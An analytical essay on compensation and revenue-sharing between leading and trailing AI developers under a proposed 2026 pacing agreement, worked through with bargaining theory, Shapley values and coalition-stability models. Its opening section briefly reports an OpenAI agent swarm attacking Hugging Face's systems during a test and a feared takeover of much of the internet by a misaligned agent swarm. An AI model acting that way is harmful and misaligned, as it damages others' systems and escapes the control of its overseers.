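# Compensation and revenue-sharing among AI developers of unequal size

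## The problem of unequal parties to an AI agreement

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. During 2026, several of their leaders began to argue that safety work could not keep up with improvements in these models, and that the industry should slow down together. A pacing agreement is a commitment by developers, or the states they operate in, to limit how fast AI capabilities advance.

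The parties to a pacing agreement would be very unequal. The leader is the party ahead in AI capability, and a trailing developer is a party behind it that could still affect the outcome. The same limit could hurt one of them badly and barely affect the other, and a party that expects to lose by signing has no reason to sign. One remedy is a side payment, or transfer, which is money or some other benefit that one party gives another to get it to join or keep to an agreement. It is unclear whether a pacing agreement would need side payments, or who would owe them to whom.

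In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called on developers to slow down how fast they improve their models. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors and that, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. According to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support.

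It is less clear how much of the plan Altman and Musk were agreeing to. Outlook India, in *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, judged that neither had endorsed all of it. Musk's first reply was three words long. Outlook India reported in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* that he then added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from release.

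### How far apart the parties are

Alberto thinks two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier and the rest will find it hard to catch them, citing revenues and benchmark scores. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, goes further and says Anthropic is winning. Anthropic has had two consecutive profitable quarters, is preparing to go public, and claims a total addressable market of $30 trillion. The $30 trillion is an estimate of all the sales the company might one day compete for, so it does not predict the company's income. As of September, Anthropic had filed its draft prospectus confidentially, so outsiders were relying on press reports rather than published accounts.

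xAI is in a different position. It raised $20 billion in a single funding round, Outlook India reports, to speed up its infrastructure and AI development. A company that has just taken investors' money in order to catch up will read a proposal to slow down quite differently from one that is already ahead.

The cost of proving compliance may also fall unevenly. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative that is hostile to the whole proposal, reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an outside evaluator. A start-up could not afford that $200 million a year. The piece concludes that pacing would protect incumbents from newcomers and from open-source models, which anyone can download and run. The worry is reasonable, but the contract is weak evidence for it, because a small developer has far less for an evaluator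 to inspect and might pay far less.

The gap between states is clearest in computing capacity, the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. In an essay on the United States and China in 2028, Anthropic claims that the democracies have a substantial lead in compute, partly because of American export controls on chips. Anthropic supports those controls, so it is not a neutral source, but its claim about who has the chips does not depend on that support.

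### What the proposals of 2026 ask for

In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would require. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories agreed on little else. In the personal comments that The Decoder collected in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one OpenAI researcher says he does not know what form the tools should take, and a Google employee thinks pacing could do more harm than good but would rather have a plan than panic.

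The signatories argued that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) makes the same point using the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both held back. The textbook version has two identical players, who need a way to enforce their agreement but have no need to compensate each other. Nolan's sources say the labs want that kind of enforcement, through a neutral body that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. But the same rules burden unequal parties differently, and the employees' request for tools does not address this.

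Amodei's September essay is more specific. He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access of the kind its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
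3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

None of the steps Amodei lists includes a payment or any other transfer between developers. He claims that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". By this argument, transfers would be unnecessary because nobody loses ground if everyone slows together. That suits the leading company, but an arrangement that preserves its commercial advantage keeps a trailing developer in second place or worse for as long as the agreement lasts.

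In a passage of the essay that The American Conservative quotes, Amodei also calls regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method, since it would cover those that refuse to join voluntarily. A legislature can require companies to comply without paying them, which is probably the best reason for leaving compensation out of a domestic scheme. But this depends on a government that wants to legislate, and its laws would not bind companies in other countries. Amodei's follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), develops the legislative route with five principles, none of which involves transfers between companies: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

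In that second essay, Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it sometimes does this but says that it sometimes does not. Revenue that a company forgoes is not a side payment, because nobody else receives it in return for doing something. Anthropic came a little closer to offering a side payment in June, when it said it would pay its "fair share" if AI companies earned transformative profits. The Decoder reports that offer as part of a plan for responding to mass unemployment, so the money would go to the public and not to rival developers.

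The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the only one of these texts that companies have signed as companies. President Donald Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The text, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to four layers of control over its own models: internal monitoring during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the companies will meet to set standards, but that the accord creates no common auditor or single testing method. The accord is voluntary, and MercoPress's *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) notes that it sets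 no consequences for breaches.

On 3 December officials met the six companies and settled some dates, CNA (2026) reported, citing the White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards, and each will aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance. They also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026).

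Neither the accord's four layers nor its December milestones limit how fast anyone may advance. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Because the accord slows nobody down, there is little to compensate anyone for, which may be part of the reason six rivals could sign it.

### What a slowdown costs and yields

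A real limit on pace would affect a developer in at least four ways, and each would affect the leader and a trailing developer differently.

| Effect | The leader | A trailing developer |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | Loses income from models it would have released first | Loses less, because it sells less; may keep customers who would have moved to the leader's next model |
| Lead | Shrinks under a ceiling, holds under a common speed limit | Catches up under a ceiling, stays behind under a common speed limit |
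| Computing capacity | Can switch idle training chips to serving its customers | Has fewer customers, so chips bought for catching up may stand idle |
| Risk of disaster | Falls | Falls too, even if only the others slow down |

The sizes of these losses are mostly guesswork while companies keep their accounts and training plans private. Lost sales are the easiest to picture. Anthropic lost sales in 2026, when export controls took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models out of service for several weeks, as Nolan reports. Under Musk's version of pacing, companies would continue their research but withhold the results, so the leader would lose sales and little else. It would keep its technical lead, which might even grow without others seeing it.

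The second row matters most because it determines which way compensation should flow. In a guide to the antitrust risks of pacing, the law firm Holland & Knight describes several measures that companies might agree to under Amodei's second step. One is a capability checkpoint, which requires a model that shows some dangerous ability to pass alignment tests before its developer takes it further. Others are limits on training compute, on the structure of training runs, and on the use of AI systems to improve AI systems. The leader reaches a checkpoint first and has to wait, while the developers behind it continue at full speed until they reach it too. A fixed cap on training compute has much the same effect, since it first restricts the developer that uses the most. A limit that holds every developer to the same rate of improvement instead preserves the existing order. The claim that no developer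 loses its commercial position under pacing is therefore true of only some designs, and the leader and the trailing developers can be expected to prefer opposite ones.

Idle capacity also affects Nvidia, which signed the accord but trains few frontier models of its own. Its main business is selling chips to the other signatories, and a cap on training compute would reduce its orders.

The parties would have to weigh all this against the gain in safety. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a misaligned swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work would greatly reduce the danger. Someone who shares that view will think a slowdown is worth almost any sacrifice. Trump evidently puts more weight on the lead, since Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The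 two could therefore disagree about whether there was anything to gain from the same terms.

### Forms of compensation and the basic arithmetic

Cash is the simplest form of compensation, but the parties must agree on an amount in advance, when nobody knows what a year's lead in AI is worth. A revenue share avoids this by promising a percentage of future receipts, so the payment grows if the payer does well, but the recipient has to trust the payer's accounting. Equity makes the recipient a part-owner of its rival, so it profits from the rival's success and has less reason to race against it.

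The remaining forms of compensation are not financial. A leader can give a trailing developer access to its models, which requires little of the leader but helps the recipient catch up, particularly if it trains its own models on the outputs (distillation). The leader can provide computing capacity, which is valuable to a developer short of chips but also makes that developer a stronger competitor if it later leaves the agreement. It can also offer votes on when the limits tighten, when they lift, and who checks compliance. Votes require no cash, but a leader may find them the hardest concession to make.

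The size of the side payment needed depends on two quantities. A party's disagreement payoff is what it expects to get without an agreement. The surplus is the amount by which the parties' combined payoff under the agreement exceeds the sum of their disagreement payoffs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that if the race continues, the leader expects to be worth 100 and a trailing developer 20, after accounting for the chance of disaster. A common speed limit would raise the leader to 130, because disaster would be less likely and it would keep its lead. It would lower the trailing developer to 10, because that developer could no longer overtake the leader. Together they would have 140 instead of 120, a surplus of 20.

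The trailing developer will refuse this deal without a side payment. It needs at least 10 to be no worse off, and the leader can pay up to 30 before it would rather keep racing. Any payment between 10 and 30 leaves both better off.

If the agreement sets a ceiling instead of a speed limit, the leader might fall to 85 while the trailing developer catches up and rises to 50. There is still a surplus, of 15, but the trailing developer must now pay the leader between 15 and 30. A trailing developer that depends on investors for funding could be the party least able to pay this in cash, so it might pay in equity or a share of later revenue instead.

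If the limit leaves the two parties with less in total than the race would, no payment between them can make it worthwhile for both. This can happen even when the limit is good for the world, because most of the people a disaster would harm are not parties to the agreement. The money would then have to come from outside, presumably from governments.

Besides paying a weaker party to agree, a leader can make that party's disagreement payoff worse. Export controls have this effect on China whatever their purpose. Amodei defends them as a way to keep Beijing from overtaking the United States during a slowdown. According to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he wants pacing to be accompanied by restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. China would thus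 be asked to limit its own progress while the restrictions on its chips stayed in place. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. Such pressure can reduce the compensation a weaker party will accept for signing, but only if that party is willing to negotiate at all.

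## Bargaining theory: who pays whom, and how much

In the invented speed-limit example above, any payment between 10 and 30 from the leader would have left both developers better off than racing. Much of a real negotiation would be about where in this wide range to settle. Bargaining theory predicts the settlement from what each party would get without a deal and how well each can hold out for better terms.

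### Nash's solution

The mathematician Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagined two highly rational people who know each other's preferences and bargain equally well. He did not model their haggling. He wrote down conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet, and proved that only one outcome meets all of them:

1. No other available deal would be better for both people.
2. If the two are in interchangeable positions, they gain equally.
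3. Taking away options that they would not have chosen leaves the outcome as it was.
4. The units for measuring each person's satisfaction make no difference.

The outcome is the deal that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u is what a party gets from the deal and d is its disagreement payoff. Multiplying the gains favours balance, since 10 and 10 have a product of 100, while 15 and 5 have a product of 75. If the parties can pay each other in money, and each values an extra dollar about the same however many it already has, each gets its disagreement payoff plus half of the surplus. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky later replaced the third condition with a different one, but their rule also halves the surplus in this case.

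Equal bargaining skill is a strong assumption. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten dropped it in 1972, as Anbarci and Sun recount, and proposed a version with unequal weights:

(u₁ − d₁)ʷ × (u₂ − d₂)¹⁻ʷ

The exponent w is the first party's bargaining weight, which represents its negotiating strength. If the parties can pay each other, the first party gets d₁ plus a fraction w of the surplus. A weight of one half gives Nash's equal split.

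A party can be strong because it has a high disagreement payoff, meaning it would do well even if the talks failed, or because it has a high weight, meaning it is good at capturing the gains from a deal. A lead in AI capability clearly gives a developer a high disagreement payoff. It is much less obvious that the lead also gives a high weight, and assuming so risks counting the same lead twice. Gerchak (2015), in *On the Non-Symmetric Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, complains that negotiation researchers have begun using weights to represent power without understanding well what the weights imply. Unless something independent of the outcome explains a party's weight, the weight only restates the split the parties reached.

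### Patience as bargaining weight

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 explanation was a model in which two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money. The other player either accepts the proposal or waits a round and makes a counter-offer, and this can go on forever. Neither player can commit to a final offer, and both would rather have the money sooner. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) sets out the model in detail.

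Each player reasons about what the other would get by refusing. It offers exactly that much and no more, and the other accepts, since waiting would bring nothing better. If a dollar in the next round is worth δ₁ today to the first player and δ₂ to the second, then the first player gets this share:

(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

When the rounds are very short, it no longer matters who goes first, and player 1's share becomes r₂ / (r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which the two players discount the future. Suppose the leader discounts at 5 per cent a year and a trailing developer that is short of cash discounts at 20 per cent. The leader's share is then 20/25, or 0.8. The leader gets the larger share because it can wait more easily, even though the players in the model settle immediately.

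The result depends on the kind of cost that delay imposes. If every round costs each player a fixed sum, rather than a percentage of what it stands to gain, the player with the lower cost takes all or nearly all of the money, even when the difference in cost is tiny.

In another version, the players do not mind waiting but fear that the talks will collapse. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) showed that this version also leads to Nash's solution, given the right disagreement point. When the players worry much more about collapse than about delay, their weights become nearly equal. So if developers suspended the race while they talked, and feared that it would resume, an equal split of the surplus would be a fair guess. If they kept racing during the talks, the developer that could better withstand the delay would have the advantage.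 That is probably the leader, which has more revenue, though it also has more to lose if a disaster happens before they reach a deal.

The economist Rasmusen gives a reason to doubt that large bargaining weights would last. In his model, whoever has the bigger share loses more if talks break down, and so has less reason to be tough.

### Two developers and a prize of 100

Suppose advanced AI is worth 100 to whichever of two developers wins the race to build it. The leader wins with probability 0.8, but racing carries a 0.3 probability of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Their disagreement payoffs, which are what they can expect without a deal, are therefore 0.7 × 0.8 × 100 = 56 for the leader and 0.7 × 0.2 × 100 = 14 for the trailing developer.

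A slower pace would cut the risk of disaster to 0.1. The two could then expect 90 between them instead of 70, a surplus of 20. Under Nash's rule each gets half the surplus, which brings the leader's total to 66 and the trailing developer's to 24.

Who must pay whom to reach those totals again depends on what the slower pace does to the lead.

| Effect on the lead | Leader's chance of winning | Payoffs without payment (leader, trailing) | Smallest payment needed | Payment for an equal split | Payment if the leader's weight is 0.8 |
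|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.8 | 72, 18 | None | Leader pays 6 | None |
| Trailing developer catches up | 0.6 | 54, 36 | Trailing developer pays 2 | Trailing developer pays 12 | Trailing developer pays 18 |
| Locked in | 0.9 | 81, 9 | Leader pays 5 | Leader pays 15 | Leader pays 9 |

If the lead is frozen, both developers gain without any payment, the leader by 16 and the trailing developer by 4. An equal split of the gains would still require the leader to pay the trailing developer 6, but they could sign without it. In the other two cases, one developer would be worse off than in the race without a payment, so the other must at least make up its loss.

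If the leader's bargaining weight is 0.8, no payment is due in the frozen case, because a frozen lead divides the surplus in proportion to the odds of winning and so already gives the leader 80 per cent. A leader that opposed transfers could therefore argue that pacing would freeze the lead, so that nobody needs compensation, which is a factual claim about the design of the agreement. It could also argue that its bargaining strength matches its lead, but that is only a prediction that it would win the negotiation.

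The example also shows how far the leader's chance of winning can shift before either developer needs to be paid. The leader does better than in the race as long as its chance stays above about 62 per cent, and the trailing developer does better as long as the leader's chance stays below about 84 per cent. The leader could therefore give up nearly 18 points and still sign without payment, but the trailing developer would want money after losing just over 4. A common speed limit may therefore not be acceptable to all without transfers, since even a slight shift in the leader's favour would use up the trailing developer's whole gain.

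Few people expect the lead to stay constant, so a pause that fixes the gap in capability can still change each side's odds of winning. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models two rival countries, assumes that both stop capability research and that the gap therefore stays fixed. Under such a pause, a trailing developer that was about to open a large data centre loses more than one that had run out of ideas, even if both are seven months behind. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that the United States has a seven-month lead over China, and accepts that a state's incentive to sign may depend sensitively on the size of the gap. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), a state that is ahead may refuse to cooperate even on safety, for fear that its rival will gain on it.

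The risk figures in the example are also invented, and those in published models vary widely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe when countries race and treats a complete pause as fully safe. With those numbers and the example's odds of winning, racing is worth 68 to the leader and 17 to the trailing developer. A complete pause creates a surplus of 15, and sharing it equally brings their totals to 75.5 and 24.5.

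The simulations in *Agreements Have a Clock* are far more pessimistic, with a catastrophe in 80 per cent of full-speed races and in 27 per cent of cases after a mutual pause of 12 months. On those figures, racing is worth only 16 to the leader and 4 to the trailing party. The surplus is 53, and splitting it equally gives them 42.5 and 30.5. The trailing party's share of the total rises from about a quarter to more than 40 per cent. Because a lead is worth little if the race will probably end in catastrophe, most of what the parties divide is surplus, and the bargaining weights matter more than the disagreement payoffs. Both parties would accept almost any design without payment, since the trailing party would sign unless its chance of winning under the agreement fell below about 5 per cent.

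In the same simulations, the risk is 29 per cent when only one country pauses for the year. If that estimate is even roughly right, having the second country pause too adds very little safety. A leader willing to pause alone would then be paying its rival mainly to protect its own lead.

The trailing developer may also have an outside option, such as leaving the talks and selling itself to a larger company. A 1989 survey by Binmore and his co-authors shows that such an option has no effect on the bargain unless it is worth more than the party would have got by staying. If the developer expects 24 from the bargain, an offer of 20 from the larger company changes nothing, because the leader knows the developer would not take it. An offer of 30 forces the leader to match it, leaving the leader with 60. This result may not be robust, since the survey also notes that Harsanyi and Selten reached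 very different conclusions about outside options from a similar model.

### Three developers: the core and the Shapley value

The turn-taking model no longer predicts a single split once there is a third player. In an example from Binmore and colleagues, three players take turns proposing a split, and any division can be an equilibrium as long as a dollar in the next round is worth at least 50 cents today. Theorists therefore tend to analyze larger groups by asking what each possible coalition could get for itself.

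Take three labs that would be worth 40, 15 and 5 if each went its own way.

| Labs that sign together | Joint worth |
|---|---|
| A alone | 40 |
| B alone | 15 |
| C alone | 5 |
| A and B | 75 |
| A and C | 55 |
| B and C | 25 |
| A, B and C | 100 |

*Cooperative Games* (Serrano 2007) defines the core as the set of divisions that no coalition can improve upon by making its own arrangement. Lab A must get at least 40, since it can get that alone. A and B together must get at least 75, so C can get no more than 25. Once every coalition is taken into account, any division in the core gives A between 40 and 75, B between 15 and 45, and C between 5 and 25. Those ranges rule out an equal three-way division of the 100, but they still leave the labs much to negotiate.

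The core can also be empty. Suppose the pairs could achieve more by themselves: 90 for A and B, 70 for A and C, and 45 for B and C. These amounts add up to 205, and because each lab belongs to two pairs, satisfying every pair would take half of that, or 102.5. The three labs have only 100 to divide, so whatever payments they agreed on, two of them could do better by signing without the third.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, gives a single division of the total among the labs. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. If the labs sign one after another and each receives whatever its signature adds to the total, a lab's Shapley value is the average of what it receives over all possible signing orders.

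| Order of signing | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| A, C, B | 40 | 45 | 15 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 15 | 25 |
| B, C, A | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| C, B, A | 75 | 20 | 5 |
| Average | 56.7 | 29.2 | 14.2 |

For n players, the general formula is:

Value of player i = Σ [(s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

The sum runs over every coalition S that includes the player, s is the number of members in S, and v is what a coalition is worth. The fraction is the probability that the player is the last member of S to arrive.

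Shapley proved that no other rule divides the whole total, treats players who contribute the same alike, gives nothing to a player who adds nothing, and gives the same answer whether one divides two games separately or adds them together first. The last property is mainly a mathematical convenience. Serrano prefers a later proof by Peyton Young, which replaces the last two properties with the principle that a player's pay should depend only on what it contributes.

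In this example the Shapley shares lie in the core. A and B together get about 85.8, more than the 75 they could have without C, and the other pairs are also better off staying. This is because each lab adds more when more of the others have already signed. C, for instance, is worth 5 alone but adds 25 when it completes the agreement. Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, called such games convex and proved that their Shapley value is the centre of gravity of the core's corners, which here are the payoffs from the six orders in the table.

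If pacing froze the labs' positions, they would split the 100 in the proportions 40 to 15 to 5, giving them about 66.7, 25 and 8.3 before any payments. To reach the Shapley shares, Lab A would have to pay 4.2 to B and 5.8 to C, a total of 10. The smallest lab receives the larger payment because its signature matters more than its size suggests.

How much more depends on whether the others could manage without it. Suppose a pact of only two labs achieved nothing, because a single racer could still cause a disaster. All three signatures would then be equally necessary, and the Shapley value would split the surplus of 40 evenly, giving C 18.3 instead of 14.2. Serrano gives a parliamentary example with the same logic. Two parties hold 48 seats each, four hold one seat each, and passing a law takes 51 votes. The Shapley value gives each tiny party a tenth of the power, ten times its share of the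 seats, because the large parties compete for its vote. A small lab would have this sort of influence only if its refusal could spoil the agreement.

All these figures assume that a coalition's worth does not depend on what outsiders do. Serrano explicitly leaves the effects of outsiders' actions aside, but they are central to pacing, since A and B cannot be sure of their 75 while C is still racing. They also affect what a member can gain by leaving while the others stay, which the core does not address.

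### Rival standards of fairness

Binmore and colleagues say their theory, which predicts what bargainers will agree to, has only peripheral relevance to whether an agreement is just. Negotiators still appeal to fairness, and they can choose among at least four standards that lead to different payments.

The 66 and 24 in the two-lab example follow the equal-gains standard. The best argument for this standard is that neither developer can create any of the surplus without the other's agreement, so neither has a better claim to the 20. But equal gains takes the disagreement payoffs as given, so if the leader got ahead unfairly, or holds the trailing developer back by pressuring its suppliers, the result reflects that advantage.

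A contribution standard would pay each party for what it adds. With two parties, the Shapley value gives the same answer as equal gains, so the two standards differ only with three or more. The contribution standard is attractive because it rewards companies whose signatures make a real difference and gives nothing to a company that merely wants to be on the list. But when the contribution is restraint, the standard may pay most to the developer that was behaving most dangerously, because that developer may add the most by stopping. Measuring contribution by past investment or success leads to a different rule, under which each party gains in proportion to its disagreement payoff. In the example, this rule gives 72 and 18, the same as a frozen lead without payment.

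Dividing the gains by need would instead favor the poorer side. An extra billion dollars matters far more to a poor country than to a rich one, and a state without its own AI industry could lose jobs to AI while earning nothing from it. This argument is strong between states but weaker between companies, since a trailing developer's needs are mostly those of its shareholders, who chose to take a risk. The leader can also refuse a division based on need. An equal division of the 90 would give each side 45, but the leader can expect 56 by racing, so a voluntary deal could give the trailing side at most 34.

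Under the least demanding standard, compensation for loss, a developer is owed only enough to leave it no worse off than in the race. In the example, this requires no payment if the lead is frozen, a payment of 2 from the trailing developer if it catches up, and a payment of 5 from the leader if the lead is locked in. The standard is practical because the sums are small and the parties need to estimate only the losses, not the whole value of the agreement. But whoever pays keeps the rest of the surplus. With a locked-in lead, the leader ends up with 76 and the trailing developer with 14, the same as the trailing developer would have had from racing. A developer that gains nothing from signing has little reason to care whether the agreement survives.

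Compensation for loss seems the best starting point because it is the minimum needed to get a signature. A trailing developer would have good grounds to ask for more, and equal gains is the easiest target to defend because the agreement needs both signatures. Experiments can test how closely people follow such standards when they bargain.

### Hidden strength and threats made for payment

Nash assumed that each party fully knows the other's preferences, and the worked example assumed that both knew the odds. AI developers know much more about their own unreleased models than about their rivals'. Suppose the trailing developer has a 0.3 chance of winning, but the leader thinks it is 0.2. Racing is then worth 21 to the trailing developer, so it would turn down a fifth of the 90, or 18. The leader would consider that offer generous because it thinks racing is worth only 14 to its rival. If the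 trailing developer could prove its strength, an equal split of the gain from a deal would give it 31 instead of 24. But a developer with no hidden strength would want to make the same claim, so the leader has reason to doubt the claim even when it is true.

In a model described by Binmore and colleagues, only one player knows whether it is weak, meaning that delay would hurt it badly, or strong. In some equilibria, a weak player accepts the opening demand, while a strong one refuses, waits a round, and gets better terms. Refusing proves strength because waiting would hurt a weak player too much to be worthwhile. If AI developers kept racing in the meantime, the delay would also harm everyone else. In other equilibria, weak and strong players behave identically and nobody learns which type the player is.

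Inspection would be a more direct method, but it would expose what developers most want to hide. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* warns that cooperation may require states to disclose sensitive information to each other. Yet *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) predicts that every party will demand assurance that the others have no secret AI projects. If inspectors revealed anything about capability to give that assurance, the price of a deal would also change.

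The trailing developer's beliefs about danger can also raise the price. If it thinks that racing is no riskier than the slower pace, it values the race at 18 instead of 14, and splitting the remaining surplus equally would then give it 26 instead of 24. The trailing developer therefore gains by seeming unworried, and the leader cannot easily tell whether it is sincere or holding out for more money.

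Nash's 1950 paper also covered only cases in which neither person can affect the other without consent, but AI developers can. In the model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), each firm's profit falls as its rival's capability rises, and a disaster ends the profits of both. Nash extended the theory to situations with threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). In that version, each party first commits to what it will do if the talks fail, and these commitments set the disagreement payoffs.

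When the parties split the gain from a bargain equally in money, a threat helps the party making it if carrying it out would hurt the other party more. The leader could threaten to cut off its rival's access to chips or models. If that raised the leader's chance of winning to 0.9 without changing the risk, the race would be worth 63 to the leader and 7 to the rival. The leader's share of the bargain would then rise from 66 to 73, and the rival's would fall from 24 to 17.

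The trailing developer can demand more by threatening to abandon all safety precautions. Suppose doing so would double the probability of disaster to 0.6 without changing the odds of winning. Racing would then be worth 32 to the leader, a drop of 24, and 8 to the trailing developer, a drop of only 6. The leader would lose more because it has more at stake. Splitting the gains from an agreement equally now leaves the leader with 57 and the trailing developer with 33, and if the agreement freezes the lead, the leader's payment rises from 6 to 15. Such threats are most profitable for the party with the least at stake, and a scheme that pays for restraint might attract companies that would never have raced seriously.

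Such threats have limited force because carrying them out would hurt the party that made them. Binmore and colleagues share the economist Thomas Schelling's doubt that people can often bind themselves to a final offer, and a leader could dismiss a threat that its rival would regret carrying out. A party that cannot bind itself to a threat may be equally unable to bind itself to restraint. Stronger commitments would not necessarily help the parties agree, either. Vincent Crawford studied bargainers who commit themselves to demands before they know how much they would lose by backing down. He found that they sometimes reach an impasse, and that increasing that loss need not make an impasse less likely.

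## Coalition theory: whether payments can keep every member in

The Shapley shares in the three-lab example gave every lab, and every pair of labs, more than they could get on their own. But a lab that leaves may do better than it would in a race. If the other two keep to the agreement, it can return to full speed while they hold back, and still get some of the safety that their restraint provides. A member's leaving payoff is what it gets if it quits while the others keep the agreement. A split that seems fair and leaves every lab better off than racing can still fail if it gives one member less than its leaving payoff.

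Economists have studied this problem most closely in environmental treaties. A country that stays out of a climate treaty gets the same climate as the members without paying for it, and no court can make it join.

### Why stable coalitions tend to be small

The standard definitions come from a model of price-fixing in *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983). In the model, all firms are identical, and some form a cartel and restrict their output to raise the price. The others sell at the same high price without restricting their output, so they always earn more than the members. The economist George Stigler had noticed the same thing about mergers, whose promoters get "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation" from other firms.

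A cartel is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving while the others stay, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. A cartel can hold together even when outsiders earn more, because a member that leaves pushes the price down and then has to sell at the lower price. With a finite number of firms, some stable cartel always exists. In d'Aspremont and colleagues' example, however, the stable cartel has exactly three members in any industry with four or more firms.

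Treaties between identical countries run into much the same limit. A text from the FAO, the United Nations agency for food and agriculture, sets out a simple case by the economist Scott Barrett. Each country's net benefit is

wQ − cq²/2

where Q is the total cut in pollution by all countries, q is the country's own cut, and w and c are constants. Let both constants equal 1. A country acting alone then cuts pollution by 1 unit, since any further cut would cost it more than it gains. The members of a treaty take each other's benefits into account, so if there are k of them, each cuts k units. With ten countries in the world, the payoffs are as follows.

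| Members of the treaty | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

Each country gets 9.5 without a treaty and more than five times as much under a treaty of all ten, but each would then have a strong reason to quit. No treaty with more than three members is internally stable, and a treaty of three achieves only 12 per cent of the possible gain.

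Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used two models to reach a similarly pessimistic conclusion, that treaties no outside body can enforce achieve little when many countries share the resource. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) review later work in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* and report that agreements without additional incentives typically have two or three members.

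Real treaties are much bigger than the models predict. Harstad reports in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* that the average environmental agreement has 25 member countries, and more than three quarters have over five. One likely reason is that many treaties require little beyond what their members would have done anyway. The models are therefore better at predicting whether countries will make costly cuts than how many will sign.

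### The transfer test

If three countries have a stable treaty, they might pay a fourth to join. In *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) found that members can enlarge a coalition with payments financed from their own gains, but only with some form of commitment.

In the ten-country example, a treaty of four is worth 56 to its members. The fourth country would get 15.5 by staying out, so it needs at least that much to join, which leaves 40.5 for the original three. They had 34.5 before, so paying the fourth to join raises each one's share by 2, to 13.5. But each could then get 15.5 by quitting, so the payment works only if the original three have somehow committed to staying. Even then, they would do best by paying only two countries to join and leaving the other five outside.

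Eyckmans and Finus (2009), in *An Almost Ideal Sharing Scheme for Coalition Games with Externalities*, give the general test for members of any size. Payments can make a coalition internally stable only if its total worth is at least the sum of its members' leaving payoffs:

v(S) ≥ Σ Lᵢ

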